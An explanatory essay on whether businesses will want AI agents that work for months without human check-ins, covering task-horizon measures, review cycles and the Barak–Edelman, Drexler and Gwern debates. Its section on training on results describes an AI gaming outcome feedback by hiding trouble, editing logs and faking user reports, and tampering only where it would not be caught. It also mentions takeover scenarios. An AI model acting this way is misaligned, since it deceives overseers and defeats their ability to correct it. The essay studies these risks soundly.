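# AI agents working for months without human check-ins: will commercial demand produce them?

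## What it means for an AI agent to work for months unsupervised

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, together with the software that runs it. The model reads a request, calls a tool such as a search engine, code editor or payment system, and uses the result to choose its next call, repeating this until it finishes or somebody stops it. Companies already pay for agents that write software and sort customer requests, and some of the jobs they assign have grown longer. People disagree about whether companies will go on to buy agents that run for months without human check-ins, or only agents whose jobs are short enough for a person to review.

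Whether commercial demand will produce such agents matters because some scenarios of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, assume an AI that can carry out a plan for months without help. In one such scenario, TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, an AI combines social engineering with long-horizon planning. If customers want an AI that can work alone for that long, developers will build it as an ordinary product, but it is unclear whether any customers do. A company that wants its invoices paid or its code written has no obvious use for an agent that nobody checks for months.

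A good part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "working for months", which people use of at least four different lengths of time.

### Four lengths of time

A model's *task horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the working time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, and METR, the research organisation behind the paper, still publishes it for new models. An agent's *run length* is the clock time it works on one task before it stops. The *unsupervised interval* is the clock time between consecutive human check-ins. A check-in is any point at which a person inspects the agent's work and can correct or stop it. The *deployment lifetime* is the clock time that one agent, with its memory and permissions, stays in service.

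Suppose a company has used an agent for six months to pay its suppliers' invoices. Each invoice would take a clerk about ten minutes, and every Friday an accountant reviews the week's payments. The deployment lifetime is six months, and the unsupervised interval is one week. The run length is the time the agent spends on one invoice, probably a minute or two. The task horizon the job requires is about ten minutes.

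An agent that processes 240 invoices a week for half a year will do about 1,040 hours of clerical work, roughly as much as a full-time clerk, but this does not show that it has a six-month time horizon. The notes to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a manager could give them to a thousand people at once. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

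Suppose an agent does a month of a programmer's work in two days, and an engineer then reviews the code. A working month is roughly 167 hours and two days are 48, so the agent has to work only about three and a half times as fast as the programmer. That speed is unremarkable, as METR finds agents typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's horizon, however, is far past the 16 hours above which METR calls its own measurements unreliable. A company could fairly advertise this as an agent that does a month of work, but it runs unsupervised for only two days, less time than the invoice agent does.

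Neither agent is much like the AI in the takeover scenarios. A closer example would be an agent that the company tells in January to cut shipping costs by April, and whose work nobody looks at until then.

| | Invoice agent | Coding agent | Shipping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon the job needs | 10 minutes | 1 month | Weeks or months |
| Run length | A minute or two | 2 days | 3 months, with long waits |
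| Unsupervised interval | 1 week | 2 days | 3 months |
| Deployment lifetime | 6 months | 2 days or more | 3 months or more |

The shipping agent would need *month-scale unsupervised persistence*, meaning the ability to pursue a goal competently for a month or more without supervision. Later steps toward the goal must depend on earlier ones. Without that condition, a payroll program would qualify, and so would the invoice agent if the accountant switched to monthly reviews.

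An agent that worked nonstop for thirty days at the pace of the coding agent would do some 2,500 hours of human work, or about fifteen working months. So a customer who wants to keep an agent busy on one goal for a month needs either a project that would take a person more than a year, or a goal whose pace depends on other people and fixed dates, such as hauliers who take a week to answer and contracts that come up for renewal in March. The second kind is surely more common in business. It consists largely of waiting, and each wait is a convenient time for someone to check on the agent.

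### What a task horizon measures

To calculate an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks in its suite and takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. It uses estimates for the remaining tasks. METR then runs each agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve that gives the agent's probability of success as a function of how long the task takes a human. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The calculation does not use the agent's own running time, which METR does not report because it varies so much with the setup.

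A model that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others, so a manager can't tell from the horizon alone which jobs are safe to hand over. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

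In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote a note on the limits of the horizon measure, which METR (2026) published in an edited version. He says the horizon measures how much serial human labour, or work in which each step has to wait for the one before, an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The first misreading he lists is that the horizon is how long an AI can work independently.

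Kwa also considered what it would mean for an AI to have a three-year horizon. The AI might be able to replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gave it the same feedback the person would have had, or it might be able to do the whole project without a manager. METR's tasks can't be used to decide between these readings, because none of them involves back-and-forth with a human, and Kwa concludes that there is no right answer. The difference matters a lot for unsupervised work, because a person on a three-year project probably talks to a manager most weeks. Under the first reading, an AI could have a three-year horizon and still be able to work unsupervised for only a week.

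There are other reasons not to convert one measure into the other. Kwa points out that the tasks in the suite are self-contained, whereas most months-long work that people do is collaborative. METR compares its human baseline to a new hire or freelance contractor who knows little about the project, and it's hard to define a month-long task for someone who stays a newcomer throughout. One also shouldn't expect the need for supervision to halve whenever the horizon doubles. In METR's version of the note, Kwa expects that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labour.

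*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to the end of August 2026, makes the same distinction. It treats human completion time as a proxy for task complexity and warns against reading it as how long an agent can safely be left unattended. The field's terminology adds to the confusion. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "horizon" for the number of actions a task requires and also calls METR's measure "autonomy time", a very misleading name because it invites the reading that Zhu and Cai warn against.

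### Check-ins and review cycles

Run length is easier to observe. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy and warns against comparing it directly with METR's horizon, partly because a more capable model may finish the same job sooner. Run length can therefore fall while the horizon rises.

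Run length also differs from the unsupervised interval. The invoice agent stops and starts hundreds of times between one Friday and the next. In contrast, an agent may work for forty minutes without pausing while a programmer watches, ready to interrupt, so it is supervised almost the whole time. Anthropic found a similar pattern among its more experienced users, who approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. A lack of approvals is therefore weak evidence that an agent is unsupervised. An agent that looks independent to the developer may also have people checking its output later, where the developer cannot see them.

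Most organisations inspect work at regular intervals, called *review cycles*, such as a review of each code change, a weekly meeting or a monthly close of the accounts. Review cycles and the idea of grading work by the gap between checks are both much older than AI. In the 1950s Elliott Jaques, a consultant to the British firm Glacier Metals, proposed measuring the level of any job by its "time-span of discretion", roughly the time for which a supervisor does not step in. Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, tested the technique in factories around San Francisco Bay. They thought it had promise for managers, whose time-spans lengthen with rank. It did badly for wage earners, and equally competent analysts got different readings for the same jobs.

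In Jaques's scheme, a manager's formal review is distinct from the moment when enough slightly substandard work has piled up for the manager to notice, which can be much later. This distinction also applies to agents. Laner and colleagues explain that slow work shows quickly, but marginally poor work tends to come to light later, sometimes much later. If a superior lets a subordinate finish several tasks before looking, three may be complete and a fourth half done before anyone learns that the first was poor.

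An accountant who checks an invoice agent every Friday will catch a supplier paid twice. But if the agent has been booking a small charge under the wrong tax heading, the error may go unnoticed for twenty weeks, until the year-end audit. For mistakes like this, the agent already goes months without an effective check, despite the weekly reviews. This suggests that companies tolerate longer gaps between effective checks than they think, which could support demand for long-running agents, but also that they have good reason to dislike those gaps.

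How long people leave an agent alone also differs from how long they *could* leave it alone, which robotics has a way to measure. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich plot a robot's effectiveness against the time since its user last paid attention to it. The robot's "neglect time" is how long its effectiveness stays above an acceptable minimum. Users who do not trust the robot will step in sooner. Olsen and Goodrich also observe that slowing a robot down can raise its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach its next obstacle. Similarly, an AI agent could run for a month without supervision because it does very little, not because it is very capable.

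Their arithmetic shows why a customer might want longer intervals anyway. If each interaction costs the user an effort *IE*, and the robot then works acceptably for a neglect time *NT*, the number of robots that one person can run at once is

(*IE* + *NT*) / *IE*.

If the accountant spends one hour of a 40-hour week reviewing the invoice agent, *IE* is 1 and *NT* is 39, and the accountant could look after 40 such agents. If the review happened every four weeks and still took an hour, the number would be 160. But each review would cover four times as many payments. If it therefore took four hours, *IE* would be 4 and *NT* would be 156, and the number would again be 40. Longer intervals save money only if the effort of reviewing grows more slowly than the work.

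### What has to last

An agent left alone for months also needs certain things to persist that long. Zhu and Cai distinguish six kinds of persistence that people tend to confuse.

- *Interaction persistence* keeps the state of a conversation from one turn to the next.
- *Task persistence* lets a job pause and resume, or continue in the background.
- *Episodic memory* stores observations and reflections from earlier encounters.
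- *Skill persistence* preserves procedures that the agent learned on earlier tasks.
- *Environmental persistence* means that the world keeps changing, or stays changed, while the agent is not looking.
- *Authority persistence* means that the agent keeps its credentials or its permission to act after the original exchange is over.

An agent that works for months without check-ins needs some of these much more than others. Authority is indispensable. If the shipping agent's access to the company's systems lapses every Friday until a manager renews it, the manager can check in every Friday, however able the agent is. Environmental persistence is a condition the agent has to cope with, since hauliers will change their prices whether or not it is watching. Task persistence and episodic memory are necessary for a single long goal, because few programs run for a quarter without a crash or a wait,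 and an agent that forgot in March what a haulier had offered in January would be useless. The invoice agent could nearly do without both, because it can drop a ten-minute job and start again. Stored skills save effort, but a strong enough model could work out the procedure again. Interaction persistence with the person who set the task matters least, because that person is not there to talk to.

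An agent can have some of these without the others. Zhu and Cai give the example of Voyager, a research agent that built up a library of reusable skills while exploring the game Minecraft but gained no authority to act outside the game. They regard lasting permissions as a different kind of risk from lasting memory, and want permissions to have spending limits, conditions for renewal and a way to revoke them. They consider the public evidence much stronger for agents that complete bounded episodes than for agents that manage obligations over weeks or months.

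An agent that works unsupervised for a long time also has to notice when its procedures have gone out of date, even if each of its tasks is short. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a long-horizon task, which has one objective and ends when the agent resolves it, from a long-lived setting, which spans many objectives and outlasts all of them. The accounts department is a long-lived setting. While the agent is paying an invoice, the objective determines what it needs to look at. Between invoices it has no objective, so if the company changes its approval rules, the agent may not find out until a payment goes wrong. At present, a person who checks in regularly can catch such changes. Without check-ins, the agent has to catch them itself. This is a different ability from finishing a long task, and a task horizon does not measure it.

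There are three views on whether business will produce something like the shipping agent. Some people expect companies to keep reviewing their agents often, because regular reviews cost little compared with a mistake that continues for months. Others expect companies to pay for months of unsupervised work, because human attention is the main expense and firms that use less of it will undercut those that use more. A third group thinks the ability will arrive whether or not any company asks for it, as a by-product of progress that customers fund for other reasons.

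## The case that companies will keep agents on short review cycles

A company can want an agent that does a year's worth of work and still want to look at that work every Friday. People who expect short review cycles to last are therefore not betting against AI progress. The main writings on this side assume that AI will outdo people at a great deal of technical work. Put together from several authors, the argument has four premises:

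1. Most valuable work comes in products that someone can judge on their own merits.
2. Agents work faster than people and in parallel, so a month of human work need not take a month.
3. Business goals change, so an owner wants regular chances to redirect the work.
4. Whoever is liable for an error wants to catch it early.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that few customers need an agent to work unchecked for months, and premises 3 and 4 imply that few would choose to let it, even if it could do the work. For some work, premise 1 or 2 is false but premises 3 and 4 are true, and a company would probably still check that work often.

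### Judging finished work

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), divide work by whether its goals are short-term or long-term. Software developers and architects have short-term goals, because a client can evaluate each product they deliver on its own. The head of a company has long-term goals, because nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. In their terms, picking shares to maximise next week's return is a short-term goal, and planning to maximise a firm's market value over the next decade is a long-term one.

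Work counts as short-term if people can evaluate it soon after it is finished, however long the product lasts and however much labour it takes. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A month of programming is short-term work if good tests exist on the day the code arrives, so an agent that does it in two days counts as a short-term AI. Barak and Edelman also expect judging work to be easier than doing it, as is often the case in computer science. Undergraduates can follow quantum mechanics, for example, although it took thousands of years to discover.

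They expect developers to find short-term work easier to train for as well. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour. Suppose the reward comes only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. The system then reaches the reward with probability

(1 − *p*)^*H*.

If an AI agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it succeeds on about 37% of attempts at a 100-step task, but on only about one attempt in 23,000 at a 1,000-step task. This assumes that the agent can't recover from a mistake and gets no credit for partial progress. Coding agents can often undo a mistake, and since 2022 developers have made reinforcement learning work on coding tasks with many steps, so the obstacle looks smaller than it did then. Some critics also expect training on final outcomes to produce better agents than training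 on individual steps.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, had already argued more broadly in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI would arrive as a large collection of services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. He thinks essentially all practical tasks have natural bounds or can be given them. Even curing cancer breaks down into developing techniques, running experiments, allocating money and treating patients. Customers care about a service's scope, quality, reliability and cost. Drexler concludes that economic and military competition do not in themselves create demand for an agent with open-ended goals of its own.

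Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), replied that many complex tasks don't split into parts. His example was writing the post itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he wrote. He couldn't see how separate services would share that job, and he expected systems that learn their own internal structure to outcompete systems whose parts people can understand. Ngo may well be right about this, but his example does little to weaken premise 1, because a task that can't be divided can still be easy to review. Ngo had to hold the whole post in his head, but Drexler was still able to read early drafts and correct them.

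The case for short review cycles is weaker for work whose quality only becomes clear later. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that science needs long-term plans too. Richard Hamilton had an outline of how to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry, but its value wasn't obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The same reader pointed out that good software engineers plan a program's structure early. Code can pass every test this week and still have a structure that makes next year's changes difficult.

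Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that people can always specify what a good product is. She imagined people using short-term AIs in a cyberwar against an AI with a long-term plan, and asked how they would define "prevent hacking" as a task. Barak answered that hacking is fairly well specified, since people already catalogue and score vulnerabilities, and anyone can check whether exploit code works. Kosoy conceded that hacking was an especially bad example for her argument, but said that formally specifying many real programs would take a colossal effort, and that nobody knows how to verify that biological security measures are foolproof.

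Premise 1 seems right for invoices, most code changes and most documents. It is much weaker for precautions, because a bad one can look good for years.

### Running a company

Barak and Edelman use the head of a company as their example of someone whose work nobody can judge promptly. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Even granting that an AI could plan over years, they doubt the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage. If it did, companies that bought only short-term AIs would lose to companies that handed their strategy to AI, and this would create demand for unsupervised agents.

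An AI adviser can propose a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explain how it will improve a measure people understand, such as market share. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through an enormous number of possible replies. The strategy would work only if the company stuck to it, so the board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman think boards are unlikely to do so, since people can't agree on how good even human chief executives are. Drexler adds that an AI able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, so people would have little reason to let it choose for them.

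Barak and Edelman doubt the all-AI firm mainly because the world is chaotic. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones over days and weeks, but their advantage shrinks over longer forecasts until they do no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect the same of business strategy. If so, extra skill brings the largest gains in work with medium time horizons, such as engineering and medicine, and an AI engineer would be worth much more than an AI chief executive.

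They support this with cognitive test scores from Swedish army entrance exams. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence because boards also select for experience, charisma and connections, which would pull down the average score even if a higher score helped at every level. The scores also can't show what an AI far outside the human range would achieve.

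Kosoy thinks it is a mistake to appeal to chaos. In a chaotic system that stays within fixed limits, small measurement errors grow until no information about the starting point remains, and the probabilities of different outcomes settle into a stable pattern. Resources and technology have no such limits on the scale that matters here. Both have grown for a long time without settling, so a better planner still has plenty of opportunity to gain an advantage.

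Barak answered that one can separate the growth from the chaos. He argued that a fairly simple rule predicts the growth about as well as anything can, and that the chaotic part is noise over the long run, so a more complex strategy gains little from either. Kosoy said the claim was suspect unless he made it more rigorous. She added that fast and slow processes run side by side, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what to do today.

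Barak's answer works better for forecasting than for acting. A simple rule may predict how fast a market will grow, but a firm's share of it depends on hundreds of decisions. If two firms start out equal and one grows 1% a month faster, it will be about 3.3 times as large as the other after ten years, and it doesn't need a ten-year forecast to achieve this. Kosoy therefore seems to have the stronger argument about whether skill helps over long periods.

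But this is a weak argument for unsupervised agents, because the firm could earn its extra 1% while a person reviewed the results every month. Reviews get in the way only if a strategy looks bad at each one and nobody can explain why it is good. Barak later suggested a similar definition, in which a strategy is purely long-term if progress on short-term measures can't account for it. The dispute about AI chief executives depends largely on how many profitable strategies are like that, and neither Barak nor Kosoy offered evidence on the number.

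Ngo describes another way AI could replace a human chief executive. Once the executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution, the company gains nothing by keeping a person in the post. The separate systems then merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with the goal of maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

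A board could supervise an AI chief executive, but many boards meet only a few times a year. An AI that took the job on the usual terms might therefore go a month or more between check-ins without anyone deciding to relax supervision. This is probably the clearest exception to short review cycles among ordinary business roles. A board that didn't trust its AI could meet every week, though that would take more of the directors' time.

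### Speed and parallel work

Premise 2 is true of a lot of work. Suppose a project needs 1,000 hours of human labour, of which 200 must be done in sequence and the rest can be split up and done in parallel. If agents work three and a half times as fast as people, 50 of them could finish in about 62 hours. More agents would barely shorten that, since the sequential part alone takes 57 hours. But 62 hours is under three days, and one person working alone would need about six months.

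Agents can gather experience in parallel too. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, where the manufacturer collects data from the whole fleet, trains a better driving system centrally and sends it to every car. A thousand cars can gather as much data in a day as one car would in almost three years. So a company that wants an experienced agent may not have to leave one in service for years.

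Some people go further and argue that short-lived AIs could automate most tasks. A fresh copy of an agent would read the relevant files, do one job, hand in the result and stop. One copy might write code and test it in a closed environment, with permission to propose a change but not to release it. Engineers can rerun a failed job from the same starting point to see what went wrong, and mistaken beliefs can't build up in an agent that starts afresh each time. Drexler argues along similar lines in a later review, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes persistent existence as vital for organisms but optional for AI systems.

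Barak and Edelman give a reason to think that learning on the job matters less for AI than for people. A worker takes in perhaps 2 million tokens (short pieces of text) a year, while developers train a large model on about a trillion. They equate this with 5 million years of a worker's reading, though by their own figures it is half a million. Either number is a poor guide to how much an agent needs to learn on the job, because general training, however extensive, won't include details such as what a particular haulier offered in January.

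*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* makes the opposite case with the example of a person with severe amnesia, who keeps old knowledge and skills but can't learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office tasks by following written instructions. But people usually fail less often at a job with experience, and a worker who forgets each day's work does not improve. It is unclear how far good notes can make up for this, and the answer affects how long a company will keep an agent in service more than how often anyone checks it.

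An agent's speed doesn't help when the delay comes from something else. If a manufacturer needs to know whether a coating lasts a year outdoors, the test takes a year. Premise 2 fails for long experiments like this, but they don't require long gaps between reviews, since a scientist can inspect the early readings without slowing the experiment.

Guarding a system also lasts as long as the system does, and it too breaks premise 1, because success means nothing happens. Suppose serious attacks on a company's network arrive at random, about once a year on average. Even an agent that stopped no attacks would have about a 78% chance of a quiet quarter. A manager who reviews a quiet quarter therefore learns very little about the agent, and could reasonably decide to review it less often or to test it with staged attacks.

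The speed argument also has a weakness, because an agent that does a month of work in two days gives its reviewer a month's worth of output to check every two days. If people can't check it that fast, the company has to slow the agent down or check less of its work.

### Changing goals

Even a perfectly reliable agent can spend a month on something its owner no longer wants. An agent told to cut shipping costs by April might sign the cheapest hauliers in February, when the company has just decided to compete on delivery times. A weekly conversation would have prevented this. Drexler makes the same point about design work, calling human oversight "not an impediment, but a source of value". Clients often find out what they want by looking at a draft, so reviewing drafts is part of the service.

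He distinguishes strategic from tactical decisions. Tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance and high-speed trading, reward responses faster than any person can give, so competition pushes people to hand over control. Strategies unfold over months or years, which leaves time for people to deliberate and to revise them after adopting them. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, although it provides for very fast retaliation. Similarly, a company could let an agent reroute lorries overnight under rules that a manager reviews on Friday.

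This premise is weakest where the goal is simple and stable. A person who only wants more money in a bank account may not care how an agent earns it, and has little reason to redirect it. Drexler considers money-maximising agents a particularly difficult problem. His worst example is a system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. Most owners will also care about staying within the law and keeping their customers, which gives them a reason to check on the agent, but some won't.

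In the 2019 report, Drexler thought that even if demand was weak, somebody would probably build a general agent with open-ended goals unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to see it done. In his review four years later, he wrote that "we seem to be in an AI-services world", but that language models had made general agents more directly accessible than he had thought. He still thought people would probably build them, even though AI services had made them less valuable. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent synthesis of his essays, he still maintains that people can direct superintelligent-level capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas.

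### Liability for errors

The cost of many errors grows until someone notices them. If an agent overpays hauliers by £200 a day, a weekly review limits the loss to about £1,400, while a quarterly review could let it reach about £18,000. A company bearing the loss will pay for quite a lot of checking to avoid it, and in some fields checking is required. Drexler notes that law and institutional rules typically require human oversight of medical research, so he counts oversight as part of the task.

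A company has less incentive to review its agents often if somebody else bears the cost of their errors. A start-up with few assets may prefer to save on reviews and risk bankruptcy, because its customers and creditors would bear most of the loss. A review is also worth little if it can't find the error. If only the year-end audit would reveal a wrong tax heading, moving from monthly to weekly reviews just adds cost.

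Other errors do all their damage at once. An agent that guards a payment network might wrongly block every transaction for ten minutes, and no manager would learn of it in time to prevent the loss. The company has to rely on limits set in advance, such as a cap on how many accounts the agent can freeze without approval. If those limits make a week without a human check acceptable, the company may find it hard to explain why a month would be much worse.

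## The case that companies will pay for months of unsupervised work

A company that uses an AI agent to process invoices may soon spend much more on reviewing the agent's work than on running it. Suppose the agent runs 40 hours a week at £2 an hour, and an accountant who costs £60 an hour spends an hour every Friday reviewing its work. The company spends £80 a week on the agent and £60 on the review. If the agent becomes ten times cheaper, it costs £8 a week and the review makes up 88% of the bill. A company that wants to save more money has to spend less on reviews.

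The main reason to expect companies to pay for months of unsupervised work is that once agents are cheap, human time is the scarce input, and every check-in uses some of it. There are three other reasons. Employers value staff who can take a goal for a quarter over staff who need daily instructions. Firms that give their agents more freedom may outcompete firms that don't. And an agent that accumulates knowledge of a business becomes more valuable the longer it stays.

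All four arguments are at least partly right, but none shows by itself that companies will want to leave agents unsupervised for long periods. A company can benefit from a long deployment lifetime or a long task horizon and still check its agents every week.

### People as the slowest step

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made an older version of the argument about human time in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay responds to the idea that AI could stay safe as a "tool", which gives people information and leaves the decisions and actions to them. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Gwern thinks people will generally prefer agents because they want results rather than advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to be at their destination, preferably without driving.

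Tools are also slower. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if one step takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up the other steps can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a high-frequency trading algorithm accounts for half the delay in each decision, so no improvement to the algorithm can more than double the speed.

The faster the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. Suppose a coding agent takes two days to write a program and an engineer takes one day to review it. Skipping the review saves a third of the total time. If the agent becomes ten times faster, skipping the review saves five-sixths. Gwern concludes that a company might accept an AI that is much faster or cheaper than a person, even if it is worse in many respects.

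In some fields, human involvement has stopped helping. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing between moves suggested by several programs. By about 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, were increasingly deciding games. People now mostly prepare openings.

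Gwern was right that companies would turn their tools into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation, that agents make business sense and users want them. Gwern thought regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop their adoption, but that the pressure to adopt them would always be there.

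However, Amdahl's law applies only to steps that the rest of the process has to wait for. If an engineer must approve each change before the agent can continue, the approvals slow the agent down. A Friday review of finished work doesn't, because the agent can keep working in the meantime. Speed is therefore a strong reason to drop advance approvals but a weak reason to drop regular reviews afterwards.

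Gwern's example of military drones is more relevant to regular reviews. The US Air Force found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that operational pressure was leading the overseers to approve decisions without properly checking them. The same could happen at a company that doubles its number of agents every year without hiring more accountants. Each review would get shorter, until the accountants were approving payments they hadn't really looked at. The company would still hold a review every Friday, but months could pass between effective checks. Companies seem more likely to end up with unsupervised work this way than by deciding to stop reviews.

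Gwern also points out that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always limit itself to giving advice. Similarly, an agent that can work alone for a month can also work under weekly review. A company might pay extra for an agent that can work unsupervised for that long, but never use that ability.

### Leaving a good employee alone

A manager who gives an employee a goal in January and gets the result in April avoids about 65 daily check-ins. At ten minutes each, that saves almost 11 hours, and the manager also doesn't have to work out what the employee should do next. Employers pay more for people who can work this way, so they will probably pay more for agents that can too.

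But instructions tell an employee what to do next, while check-ins let the manager see the work and correct it. A good employee needs few instructions but probably still talks to the manager most weeks. Those conversations are short because there is little to correct. The employer pays extra mostly for competence, and a company could get the same benefit from a competent agent that it checked every week.

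Some reasons for letting employees work unsupervised don't apply to agents. Many employees dislike close supervision and some will resign over it, but an agent won't. The company can also keep a full record of an agent's actions. Employees have salaries and reputations to lose, which gives a manager some reason to trust them between meetings. It is less clear what would give a manager a similar reason to trust an agent.

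Bain's *AI’s Next Operating Model*, a consultancy's brief for executives, compares most of today's agents to temporary workers, because they do a task and then lose the context. It says long-running agents would be more like a "capable full-time employee". A purchasing agent, for example, would remember how each supplier negotiates and which tactics work with each one. A customer service agent would check whether a refund had actually arrived, and over thousands of cases would learn which problems the company keeps failing to solve. Bain calls such agents a potential "compounding asset" and suggests that better decisions may be worth ten times as much as the savings on labour. It offers no measurements to support this, and it sells companies advice on such changes.

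All of these benefits come from keeping an agent deployed for a long time. The purchasing agent would learn just as much about suppliers if a manager reviewed its work every Friday, and might learn more, since the manager could tell it which deals had gone badly. Bain itself wants companies to be able to override agents and reverse their actions, and thinks most organisations should not treat long-running agents as ready for broad deployment. It also warns that agents can accumulate stale or conflicting memories. An agent that wrongly concludes that a supplier always gives way will carry this mistake into every later negotiation, so accumulated knowledge gives a company more reason both to keep its agents and to check on them.

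### Training on results

Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's power to come from systems with short-term goals. *Mechanism 1*, a reply to them generally attributed to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how a company that wants only short-term work could still end up with an AI that has long-term goals.

Christiano imagines a company that wants an AI to write good code. The AI knows a lot about code, servers and users, which it learned from quick feedback, but it is no better than a person at long-term planning. The company can train it in two ways. With process-based feedback, people read the code, ask the AI to explain its decisions and judge those decisions without seeing their results. With outcomes-based feedback, they run the code, measure the resources it uses and see what users say in the first hour.

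Christiano suspects that feedback based on outcomes will often work better than feedback on individual steps. Running an engineer's code is an extremely helpful way to judge it, especially when the engineer is very good and the reviewer can't follow every decision. A company that rewards only the steps its staff approve of may therefore get a weaker AI than its competitors.

However, rewarding good outcomes also rewards anything that makes outcomes look good. The AI could score well by hiding evidence of trouble, editing logs or faking user reports. The company might find out much later, when it talks to users directly or notices that visitors aren't coming back. It would then be tempted to label these incidents as bad behaviour and train the AI on them. This might teach the AI not to tamper with the measurements, or it might only teach the AI to avoid tampering that the company would later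 catch. In the second case, the AI has to anticipate what people will discover weeks after the code goes live. Each time the company catches a problem even later and trains on it, the AI has to look further ahead.

A company could get the same result without training on the incidents. Suppose 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever they can, while 5% have long-term goals and hold back. A company that discards every system it catches tampering will be left with the 5%. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the techniques of the time.

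Barak answered that a company's leaders may have a distant goal, but they give developers concrete ones, such as making a website respond faster. Different AIs would propose a feature, write it, test it and evaluate it, each with its own objective. Christiano agreed that companies will probably divide work up like this. But he compared the people in charge to non-experts overseeing senior engineers who build Amazon but care only about looking good that day. In his view, when people can't evaluate experts, they get good results from them by building up trust over long periods.

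A developer may not have to choose between the two kinds of feedback. On AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety, the researcher David Lindner discussed a method called MONA, which rewards an AI at each step for the immediate result and for how much sense people think the step makes in the long term. These judgements take human time, but the developer collects them during training and can spread the cost over all its customers.

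Christiano's argument is mainly about an AI's goals, and it doesn't show that companies will let the AI work unsupervised. An AI that was rewarded in training for results months later can still report every Friday, and a company that has just discovered faked user reports will probably want to check more often. The argument does suggest that checking individual steps will become less useful as AIs improve, because reviewers won't be able to tell good steps from bad ones. A company might then wait for the results instead, and those can take months in some jobs.

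### Competition between firms

Competition could create demand for unsupervised agents even if most managers would rather keep checking. If even a few firms cut their reviews and lower their costs without anything going wrong, the others have to follow or lose customers.

The pressure this creates depends on how much firms spend on reviews. The Friday invoice review costs about £3,100 a year, which is 0.03% of the costs of a manufacturer that spends £10 million annually. No competitor will undercut that manufacturer by dropping the review. But a firm with the same total costs that ran a thousand such agents would spend £3.1 million a year on reviews. A competitor that held an hour-long review every four weeks instead would have total costs 23% lower. The argument from competition is therefore much stronger for firms that consist mostly of agents, where it depends on whether an hour is enough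 to review four weeks of work.

Firms that check less will miss more errors. If the errors are small and frequent, they soon show up in the accounts and the careful firms do better. But a rare disaster may not happen for years. Suppose cutting reviews brings a 5% chance each year of a mistake that destroys the firm. About 77% of the firms that took this risk would still be operating after five years, and by then they might have driven some of their more careful competitors out of business.

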